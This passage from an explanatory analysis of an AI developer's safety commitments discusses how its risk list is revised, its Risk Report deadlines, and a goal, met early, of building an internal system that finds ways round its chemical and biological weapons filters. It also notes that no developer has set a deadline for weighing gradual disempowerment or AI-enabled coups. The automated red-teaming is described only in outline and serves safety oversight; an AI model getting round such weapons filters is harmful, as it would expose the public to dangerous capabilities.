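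A company could meet every review date for years by improving the wording of existing entries, without searching for missing risks. Of Anthropic's updates between March and May 2026, one clarified a definition, one changed who approves outside reviewers, and one revised the threshold for novel weapons. No new catastrophe appears in the version log for any of them.

Anthropic's deadlines for Risk Reports are easier to check. The company published the first two in February and August 2026, near the six-month limit. It has also set dated goals for its safety work. One was to build an internal system that finds ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing the system with rewards programmes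 it had run on its biological weapons filters since April.

Finishing early is encouraging, but Anthropic chose the goal, set the date and judged the result. The goal also concerned a risk for which the company already had filters, testers and a way to count successes. No developer has published a deadline for deciding whether gradual disempowerment or an AI-enabled coup belongs on its list.
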